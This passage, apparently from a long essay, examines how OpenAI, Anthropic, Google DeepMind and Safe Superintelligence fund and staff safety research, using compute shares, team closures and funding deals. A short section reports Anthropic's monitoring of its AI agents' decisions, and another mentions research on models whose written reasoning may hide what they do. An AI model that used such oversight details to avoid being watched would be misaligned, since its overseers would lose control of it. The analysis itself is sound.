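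The numbers are Kokotajlo's estimate, made four months after he left OpenAI, although he still had friends working on safety there. He may have counted only how many of the original 30 remained. If so, he left out anyone hired since, and the headcount could have been higher than 16.

A group can shrink from 30 people to 16 in eight months without any manager deciding to cut it. That takes fewer than two departures a month if the company is slow to fill the vacancies, and good candidates may hesitate to join a group whose leaders have just resigned. The official budget and the number of approved posts can stay the same. Transfers can also lower the count. Kokotajlo said that some of the Superalignment members who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

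William Saunders told the Senate that key researchers left after struggling to get resources, so a guaranteed budget and share of compute might have removed one reason for resigning. It would probably have made little difference to those who left over the company's general direction or its restrictions on publishing.

### OpenAI's AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced in October 2024 that he was resigning and that the company was disbanding his team. The team had advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were to manage AI that might equal or surpass human intellect, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. The team's work was closer to speculative safety research than anything the Microsoft or Meta teams did, but it was policy research and presumably needed few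 chips. OpenAI did not publish the team's size or say whom it reported to.

Brundage cited constraints on publishing as one reason for leaving, and he expected his research to have more impact outside the company. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* describes the end of the team as a detail "buried" in his announcement. OpenAI welcomed his plan to work on AI policy independently, in a statement carried by the news site TechBullion, but did not explain why his departure required closing the whole team.

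OpenAI was not short of money when it closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, having raised $6.6 billion that month. Its board was considering turning the company into a for-profit business. Three senior executives had announced their departures on one day in September, including Murati and McGrew, who had refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute. The AGI Readiness team closed while much of the company's leadership was changing, and it had just lost the person best placed to argue for it.

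A group of economists from the team moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, according to Quartz. OpenAI reassigned the other members, and some projects went to the Mission Alignment team, the technology site Beebom reported.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on policy research, left soon afterwards. In a farewell message to colleagues, she cited his departure and the end of the team, and wrote that she could not see a place for herself to continue this kind of work inside the company. She had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents, and digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences. Her message shows that the company's reassurance failed to convince someone who had been doing the work and would have known where it could continue, although it does not prove that OpenAI abandoned these subjects.

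### OpenAI's Mission Alignment team

Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, four weeks before Brundage's resignation, with Joshua Achiam as its head. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and to keep the company's internal operations consistent with that mission, according to the newsletter Data Phoenix. Its main job was to explain the mission to employees and the public. It was not a technical alignment group, although TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls it Superalignment's successor.

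OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and transferred the six or seven members to other parts of the company. It called the change routine and said the members would do similar work, but did not say where, according to Particle's *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*. As chief futurist, Josh Achiam was to study how the world would change in response to AI.

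OpenAI cannot have saved much by disbanding the seven-person team. Its revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in August 2026, up more than 66 percent since the end of 2025, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. That implies revenue of about $24 billion a year at the end of 2025, around the time OpenAI disbanded the team. Even at $1 million a year each, seven people would have cost about 0.03 percent of that.

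OpenAI moved some of the AGI Readiness projects to Mission Alignment in October 2024, and closed that team too about 16 months later. Any projects still running then had to move again, and OpenAI has not said where they went. Achiam's new post was the only part of the team's work that outsiders could still follow by name. He left OpenAI in July 2026, with no successor named when the news came out, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired.

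The New Yorker's reporters asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, which concerns the risk that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. An OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. One confused representative's reply is weak evidence, and in August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research. Still, if the Superalignment and AGI Readiness work had continued in other groups, the company could easily have named one of them.

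### Further changes in 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes these exits as part of a larger change of leadership before the company's expected stock market listing.

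The Financial Times reported that OpenAI also closed a team that summer, disbanding Preparedness at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the news site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

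The two sides agree on most of the facts. OpenAI has separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, now works on the implications of self-improving AI, and OpenAI did not name a new head of Preparedness. If a separate unit is a team with its own head, budget and name, Preparedness is apparently no longer one, even if the company still uses the name.

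Preparedness had lost an earlier head in a similar way, and the team survived. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the team's founder, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, moved to another research role at OpenAI in 2024.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the new arrangement as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This defence has better evidence than the others. In early August, days after the reported closure, OpenAI found that its next model had reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and slowed the model down. Someone was therefore still doing the assessments and able to affect a release, although TNW notes that OpenAI never said who made the decision. But Preparedness worked on operational safety, which managers have their own reasons to keep, so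 the survival of its work is weak evidence that speculative research will survive too.

In August 2026, Google kept Google DeepMind's AI responsibility unit, a safety team of about 90 people, but moved it to global affairs, which handles the company's lobbying and public policy (reported by the Wall Street Journal and summarised in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, 2026). The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and less aware of what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main AI model, were building.

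Two years earlier, Google had moved responsible AI teams in the opposite direction, from its research division into DeepMind, to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. The 90 people who moved in 2026 may not be the same ones, but the later move is hard to reconcile with that reason. As far as is known, neither move reduced the number of people doing the work.

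### The four closures side by side

It is not known whether any of the four closed teams had its own budget, but if one did, the budget did not stop managers from moving its staff.

| Team and date of closure | Size | Reported to | Company's reason | Business at the time | Where staff and projects went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society, March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | Cognition group | More of the work to happen inside product teams (given in 2022) | Rush to put OpenAI's models into products; 10,000 layoffs | Most staff transferred in 2022; the rest laid off |
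| Meta, Responsible AI, November 2023 | Not disclosed | Social Impact, after an earlier reorganisation | More resources for generative AI | Rush to release generative AI products | Most staff to generative AI, the rest to AI infrastructure |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None given for the team; its head resigned | $6.6 billion raised; for-profit conversion under discussion | Economists to the chief economist; some projects to Mission Alignment; other staff reassigned |
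| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, early 2026 | 6 or 7 | Not disclosed | Routine reorganisation | Revenue of about $24 billion a year, growing fast | Staff reassigned, new teams not named; head became chief futurist and left in July 2026 |

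## Anthropic: safety research funded from a shared pool of compute

Anthropic has made no known promise like OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 with AI safety as its stated purpose, but its safety researchers use the same chips as everyone else there. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and run safety experiments the next.

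Anthropic's leaders do not appear to have publicly committed to any amount of safety research, whether as a fixed share of resources, a guaranteed number of safety staff or a separate budget line. The nearest equivalent is the company's legal purpose, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose is compatible with almost any amount of safety research.

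Anthropic does publish goals. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures progress towards five, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. Other goals are much narrower. In February 2026 the company set out to build an automated system for finding holes in its own filters against chemical and biological weapons. The system was to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such holes, by January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, almost three months early.

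A target with a date gives the team some protection, because managers who take away its chips risk publicly missing the date. But Anthropic could set this target only because it knew what a finished system would have to do. Researchers who study the risks of systems that don't exist yet can rarely promise a result by a set date. The filters are also a form of operational safety, which managers already have reasons to fund.

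### Six percent of research compute

In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure for the compute used in its safety research. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the leading AI companies to slow down together, and the company wanted to show what outsiders could measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

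From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development (R&D). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improved both safety and capabilities. It also excludes compute for Anthropic's safety classifiers, which filter out dangerous uses of its models.

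The 6 percent figure leaves out classifiers, which are operational safety, so it is closer to a measure of speculative safety research. The exclusion of work that mixes safety and capabilities creates more uncertainty. If most research is mixed, as the AI Futures Project expects, Anthropic may have excluded more safety-relevant work than it counted. But the 6 percent may also include tests of models that the company was about to release, in which case speculative research received less than that.

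Reports disagree about what another figure in the disclosure, 12 percent, means. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for research done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of R&D compute used for all research done by AI, which would not measure safety research. If IT之家 is right, the share of safety compute used for research done by AI was twice the share for R&D compute overall.

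The 6 percent applies only to R&D, so safety research had a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and estimated that less than a third of this went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If R&D took the other two thirds, safety research used about 4 percent of the total, or roughly $360 million in six months. This assumes that the week in July was typical and that Anthropic defined R&D the same way in both documents.

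OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. Anthropic's figure is higher, at 4 percent, but it covers safety research across the whole company rather than a single team.

Anthropic cautions that safety research's share of compute is a poor measure of the overall effort, because the research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model. For example, a researcher studying how a finished model represents a lie has to run the model many times but doesn't have to train it. A company could assign a third of its researchers to safety and still give them a small share of its chips. Staff numbers would help measure the effort, but Anthropic does not appear to have published any for safety research.

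The caution may apply less as AI takes over more of the research. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Each AI researcher needs compute to run, in addition to the compute for its experiments, which is also why the Superalignment team's plan for an automated researcher needed a great deal of compute. A share that is ample for a team of people could be far too small once thousands of AI agents join them.

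One week can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling, and that week may not have been typical. Suppose R&D uses 100 units of compute a week, 6 of them for safety, and then a training run that was using 40 units ends. Safety's share of the R&D compute in use rises from 6 to 10 percent until Anthropic puts those chips to other work, even though safety researchers are running no more experiments than before. Anthropic would need to repeat the measurement by the same method, perhaps every quarter, to reveal a trend.

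Anthropic chose the week and did the counting itself. It calls the measurements prototypes and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. The outside evaluators would monitor figures like this one, which would be a step towards the audited reports that Lifland proposes.

The same disclosure has far more detail on monitoring. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026 and found that its live monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. Because monitoring produces these counts as it runs, a company can easily tell whether it is doing less of it. Figures for compute and staff are more valuable for speculative research, which produces no such counts.

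### A falling share of publications

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, wrote a program to collect the titles and dates of research publications from three companies. It found 86 posts on Anthropic's blog from 2021 to 2025, 59 on OpenAI's from 2016 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023.

Finke gave each title to an AI model, Google's Gemini Flash 3, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to 1. Finke then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share of safety research changed over time.

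Anthropic's share fell in what Finke calls a "very robust downwards trend", while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Finke concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from the period around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output alone might rank it level with OpenAI. The ranking is uncertain, though, because the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlap or almost overlap.

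Finke thinks the biggest fault of the analysis is that it counts every publication equally, although a post on a company's front page and a paper in an index can mean quite different things. Finke also allows that safety's share of Anthropic's research may not have changed, and that the people who build products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, may just have become more vocal and more interesting to the public. If the company published ten safety posts every year while its other posts increased from five to fifteen, safety's share of posts would fall from 67 to 40 percent.

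The sample is also small. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year, so classifying one post differently would change a year's share by about six percentage points.

A reader raised the more serious objection that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program apparently did not search. Finke accepted the criticism and expected to produce a second version. If Anthropic moved a growing share of its safety posts to that site over the years, the program would have recorded a decline that never happened.

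Another reader pointed out that AI companies rarely publish research that improves their main models. Safety's share of published research therefore probably exaggerates its share of all the research each company does. That published share could also rise because a company had become more secretive about capabilities. Finke's count is reasonable evidence that safety takes up less of Anthropic's main research page than it used to, but weak evidence that the researchers have lost resources. The single compute figure from July 2026 can't show whether they have.

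### Competition for the pool

Anthropic's customers wanted far more compute in 2026 than the company had expected. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* from The Culled Criterion, an AI-assisted news site. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). These figures imply that revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

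The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic rushed to secure capacity after demand for Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company. Anthropic signed up for as much as five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, as well as chips in SpaceX's data centres. It listed these deals in a funding announcement, republished by the investor GIC, and wrote of adding compute "at the pace our customers need".

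Customers were still running into limits in November. In a survey cited by the analyst Nick Patience, 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini. When demand exceeds its long-term capacity, Anthropic buys short-term compute at higher prices. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the cost at $5.0 billion for one quarter.

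By a rough calculation, the $360 million of compute used for safety research could have brought in nearly $2 billion if it had served customers instead. Serving customers cost less than a third of $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and brought in $16.3 billion, or at least $5.50 of revenue for each dollar of compute. The true amount would have been lower, because many customers pay a flat subscription and would not have paid more for faster service. Even so, a sales manager who wanted the chips used for safety research would have had a strong case.

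Capability researchers want more chips too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is R&D compute. If AI doubles the labour, an extra chip becomes about 1.46 times as valuable (2^0.55), because there are more ideas to test. The company then has reason to add compute until that has doubled too. The independent evaluator METR estimates that AI accounts for 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the extra compute, but on either estimate, capability researchers have become better at using chips.

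The same model also gives safety researchers a better case for more compute, if AI helps them equally. But capability research is directly part of the business plan. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to develop better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

The pool could also shrink suddenly. Anthropic has two agreements with SpaceX worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either company will be able to end them on 90 days' notice in early 2027. Much of the capacity that Anthropic has lined up for later depends on other companies' financing, buildings or permits. If SpaceX withdrew, Anthropic might have three months to decide who should lose chips. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn notes, so it would be reluctant to cut their service. Safety research could then lose a much larger proportion of its compute than the company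 as a whole, which a fixed share would prevent.

### The stock market listing and safety spending

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them at $83 each and raised about $81.3 billion, according to Patience. Even before then, it had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic could easily afford $360 million for safety research, but its managers would find it harder to decide whether to use scarce chips for it.

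The listing adds a different pressure, because investors will now see the company's results every quarter. Anthropic has about $895 billion of compute commitments, with $70 billion due in the next twelve months. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, warns that competition and infrastructure costs could hold the company back. A manager could improve a disappointing quarter by moving chips from research to serving customers. Stockholders would have difficulty forcing this, however, because the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

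Anthropic warns investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its duty to balance profit against a public purpose also implies that stockholders' returns will not always come first. But it does not appear to have told investors how much it spends on safety research or how much that spending reduces profit. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company.

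Published figures put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11 percent, which gives an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute that quarter. If safety research used 4 percent of that compute, it cost about $400 million, or more than a fifth of the adjusted operating profit. Halving the research would let the company buy $200 million less short-term compute and raise that profit by about a tenth. Investors would see a better margin, but without a separate figure for safety they couldn't tell that the improvement came from cutting safety research.

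### A shared mission or a quota

A shared mission may protect safety research better than a quota. OpenAI announced a percentage quota, but its managers still turned down the Superalignment team's requests. At Anthropic, the people who control the pool founded the company because they were worried about AI, and they hired many others who share that worry. They can give the research more than a quota would require, and if an experiment found something alarming, they could move thousands of chips to it in a day. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), which criticizes the company in other respects, describes its safety culture as "relatively strong" but still inadequate.

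Still, good intentions don't remove the commitment problem, and Anthropic's mission can even give managers a reason to lend the researchers' chips to other teams. In its safety policy, Anthropic argues that if responsible developers paused alone, they "would lose their ability to do safety research". On this view, chips that keep Anthropic at the frontier also help safety. The argument may be correct, but it doesn't establish how many chips the safety researchers should have, so a manager could use it to justify lending out their chips whether their share was 6 percent or 2 percent.

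Anthropic may also intend to do most of the research later. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 says they believe the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and would then pause and use up its lead over its rivals on alignment research. In terms of compute, this is more plausible than it sounds, because giving safety researchers all of Anthropic's R&D compute for one month would provide as much as a 6 percent share would in nearly 17 months.

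CA23 expects the lead to be shorter than a month, and people can't do 17 months of thinking in that time, although automated researchers might do some of it. The plan also depends on leaders taking chips away from capability research when their rivals are close behind and the chips are worth more than ever. OpenAI's leaders refused to do this for one team in 2023, when far less money was at stake.

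A gradual decline in safety research's share of compute would be difficult to notice, even inside the company. Suppose the pool quadruples every year, roughly as Anthropic's spending on compute has, while the compute for safety research triples. The researchers would have little reason to complain, but their share would fall from 6 percent to 4.5 percent after one year, 3.4 percent after two and 1.9 percent after four. This would matter a great deal if the research had to keep pace with the models, but would do no harm if it needed only a fixed amount of compute.

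Anthropic's staff would notice if the company closed a safety team, and they could protest or resign. They are much less likely to notice a gradual fall in safety research's share of compute, so a shared mission protects better against sudden cuts than slow ones. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has discussed reserving resources for safety work as one possible use of its compute measurements. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out most steps to slow development unless the whole industry takes them. Anthropic could publish an update to the 6 percent figure every quarter without waiting for other companies, and its leaders would still be free to reassign chips to other work.

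## Multi-year guarantees: DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI's promise of compute had a four-year term but no schedule, so it was not a true multi-year guarantee. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried for years to get firmer terms from its owner, reportedly including about ten years of funding, but failed. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that Ilya Sutskever cofounded after he left OpenAI, sought the same security from investors, raising money before it had a product to sell.

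### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build AGI, in January 2014 for somewhere between $400 million and $650 million. DeepMind's leaders later tried to regain some independence. One option they proposed was a partial spin-out, which would have made DeepMind a separate company again with Google as a part-owner. Another was a legal structure that non-profit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

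Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, also persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-out. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to allow it. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) attributes this account to the writer Sebastian Mallaby.

The $1 billion pledge would have covered about a year and a half of DeepMind's losses at the 2019 rate of about $649 million a year. Most of DeepMind's revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and a spin-out would have put that revenue at risk. An independent DeepMind would therefore still have needed Google's money, and a long guarantee would have let it leave without running out of funds.

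Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. Singh reports that DeepMind's work would instead go before an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

### Why Google could say no

Google already owned DeepMind and had no duty to negotiate. The founders could threaten to resign, but they could not take the company, its research or Google's chips with them. If Google had agreed, it would have had to pay for years of work by a laboratory it no longer fully controlled. By refusing, it could still fund DeepMind generously when it wanted to. In 2019, for example, Alphabet waived about $1.5 billion of DeepMind's debt without giving any long-term guarantee.

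A ten-year guarantee signed in April 2021 would have protected DeepMind until 2031 from a bad year at Google or a new chief executive with other priorities. But both options that Singh describes were for the whole laboratory and reserved nothing for safety research. DeepMind's own managers could have moved money from safety to capability research without breaking such a guarantee.

The refusal may have left the safety researchers with more compute. At the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026, Hoffman's entire pledge would have paid for about nine days of compute. An independent DeepMind funded by a sum that looked generous in 2021 could have been unable to train leading models five years later. DeepMind's safety researchers value their access to such models. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in the recruitment post *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that this access, knowledge of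 how the models were made and "substantial amounts of compute" allow research that would be hard to do elsewhere.

### From research to products

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Fortune (2023) called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that one team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate" progress. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) presented the changes as a way to speed up progress and develop more capable systems safely.

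The merged laboratory soon had to deliver products. A year later, Hassabis said he was learning more about launching them, and two people described growing fatigue from the pressure, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. Google then also moved the team behind its Gemini app into DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind*.

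In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control to become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change in memos published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. According to the memos, Kavukcuoglu is in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. Hassabis wrote that DeepMind had become "the AI engine room of Google". Neither memo mentions safety research.

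*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy. At the time, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release dates. One engineer said Google usually responded to a failing project with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". A guarantee of DeepMind's funding would have been most valuable at such a time, although it would not have stopped DeepMind from moving its own researchers to the late model.

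Google has also withdrawn a public promise before. In 2018 it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. Google had made the pledge unilaterally, so it could drop it without anyone else's agreement. A funding contract with a separate company would have been harder to get out of.

### DeepMind's safety researchers

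DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team is its main group working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), the team's work in 2024 was split between AGI Alignment, which included subteams on subjects such as interpretability, and Frontier Safety, which dealt with severe risks from Google's most capable models.

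The two parts had between 30 and 50 people in August 2024, depending on where one drew the boundary. They had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, almost doubling in about 20 months. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI formed and dissolved its Superalignment team. In July 2026 the DeepMind team was hiring in all its areas of work and reported "significant leadership support", but did not publish its current size.

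This is the best record of any group covered so far, and DeepMind achieved it without a guarantee. One plausible explanation is that Google can pay for research with profits from its other businesses, while OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios. But a team of 50 is a tiny expense for any of these companies, and OpenAI closed smaller teams while it was raising billions. The attitude of DeepMind's leaders may have mattered more than Google's wealth. If so, the August 2026 change of leadership could put that record at risk.

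The team's work has changed. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that AI development is now "fully in the midgame" and that the team focuses more on getting its methods into production. The team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because these took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. A newer part of the team, Deep Alignment, picks projects likely to carry over to future systems and works with the Gemini teams to put them into use.

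They have reasons for the change that don't depend on sales. They think progress on today's models can carry over to systems that could greatly speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. Some choices made now may also shape later models. If near-future Gemini models start to drive AI research themselves, someone has to align them first.

The interpretability researchers had a more practical reason. In 2024 they concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The method gave mostly negative results on practical tasks, so they moved most of their effort to other work, including probes, which look for particular signals inside a model. Probes now form part of Gemini's defences against misuse. Research with no product use had therefore led partly to operational safety, for good scientific reasons.

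The team still does speculative research. It is studying debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can evaluate them, and it is preparing for models whose written reasoning no longer shows what they are doing. Farquhar and Shah say they want to keep in mind the goal of aligning very powerful systems, though they expect the team to spend a growing share of its effort putting research into practice. They also admit that their focus on the future has probably made them late to useful work on current models.

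The change shows a weakness in using headcount to protect speculative research. A hypothetical team of 40 people that spends 80 percent of its time on speculative research has the equivalent of 32 full-time researchers doing that work. If the team grows to 60 people but the share falls to 50 percent, the equivalent drops to 30. The company would have kept any promise not to cut the team, even though the speculative work had shrunk slightly.

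Google's transfer of its 90-person AI responsibility team to global affairs raises a similar problem. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by Blueprint for Free Speech, reports that some members asked to join research teams that would stay in DeepMind, and Google refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them better inform the safety of its models. A guarantee of 90 posts would not have prevented the transfer, because all 90 posts still existed afterwards. Headcount also doesn't measure the staff's access to the people building Gemini.

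Money and jobs also cannot keep researchers who object to other company decisions. Nolan reports that Alex Turner left DeepMind's safety team in June 2026 over Google's deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, after arguing against the deal inside the company for months.

### A company with nothing to sell

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. His cofounders were Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

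SSI had no users, so its researchers could not lose chips to a surge in demand. But capability research and safety research still shared the company's compute. The founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and they did not announce a share for either. Like the guarantee that DeepMind wanted, SSI's arrangement protects research in general, and safety research still depends on the company's leaders for its share.

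SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees, and another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever put the total at $3 billion in November 2025. If SSI spent all of it on compute, the money would last about four years at Anthropic's estimated rate of spending on compute for safety research, but would cover Anthropic's whole compute bill for less than a month.

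Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the gap between SSI and larger companies was smaller in research compute than in funding, because the larger companies also have to serve customers and divide their researchers among many projects. He had a point, but Anthropic's later spending weakens it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on compute for purposes other than serving customers, twice what SSI had raised in its first year and a half.

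SSI gets much of its compute from Google, which agreed in 2025 to supply it with TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the chipmaker Nvidia have also invested in SSI. SSI does not have to meet Google's product deadlines, but it still depends on Google, which could change the terms when the supply agreement comes up for renewal.

### How long investors will wait

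In September 2024, Gross said that SSI needed investors who understood its plan to spend "a couple of years" on research and development before bringing a product to market. That period, if counted as two years from his statement, ended in September 2026. Gross was describing an expectation, and his statement didn't oblige SSI to release a product by then or its investors to keep funding it if it didn't.

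Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. SSI could refuse because its founders and investors still owned it, an option DeepMind's founders had given up when they sold their company in 2014. But SSI's funding did not keep Gross, a cofounder, from leaving for Meta in the summer of 2025. Sutskever became chief executive and said the company would stay focused on its work.

By November 2025, Sutskever was less certain about going straight to superintelligence without releasing anything earlier. He told Patel that this was still the plan, but that it might change, either because superintelligence could take a long time or because there was value in letting people see powerful AI at work. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that the company was focusing on research and that the answer would reveal itself.

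Sutskever's reasons for an earlier release were not about revenue. But a release meant to educate the public would still bring in users, and SSI would then have to decide how many chips to give them. A long wait would both test investors' patience and give Sutskever a reason to release something.

DeepMind and SSI face pressure at different times. Google can change DeepMind's budget in any year, but because Google is profitable, it seldom needs to cut a small research team. SSI's investors have already handed over their money and can't easily take it back, so its researchers are well protected at first, but less so as the money runs out. If SSI spent $1 billion a year, $3 billion would last three years, and its leaders would have to persuade investors to provide more funding well before the end of that period. Investors would then want to know when they could expect a return, and the most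 persuasive answer would be a product.

A profitable owner therefore seems the better source of funds for a small team whose work may take decades, as long as the owner's leaders continue to value that work. Investors suit a group that expects to finish before its money runs out. A contract for a fixed number of years would help in both cases, but neither set of researchers is known to have one that reserves money for safety.

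### Guarantees of staff numbers

No AI company appears to have publicly guaranteed a minimum number of safety researchers for several years. Anthropic came closest, in versions from 2024 and 2025 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it plans to take as its models become more capable. Anthropic estimated that meeting the policy's stricter security standard would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security and closely related tasks.

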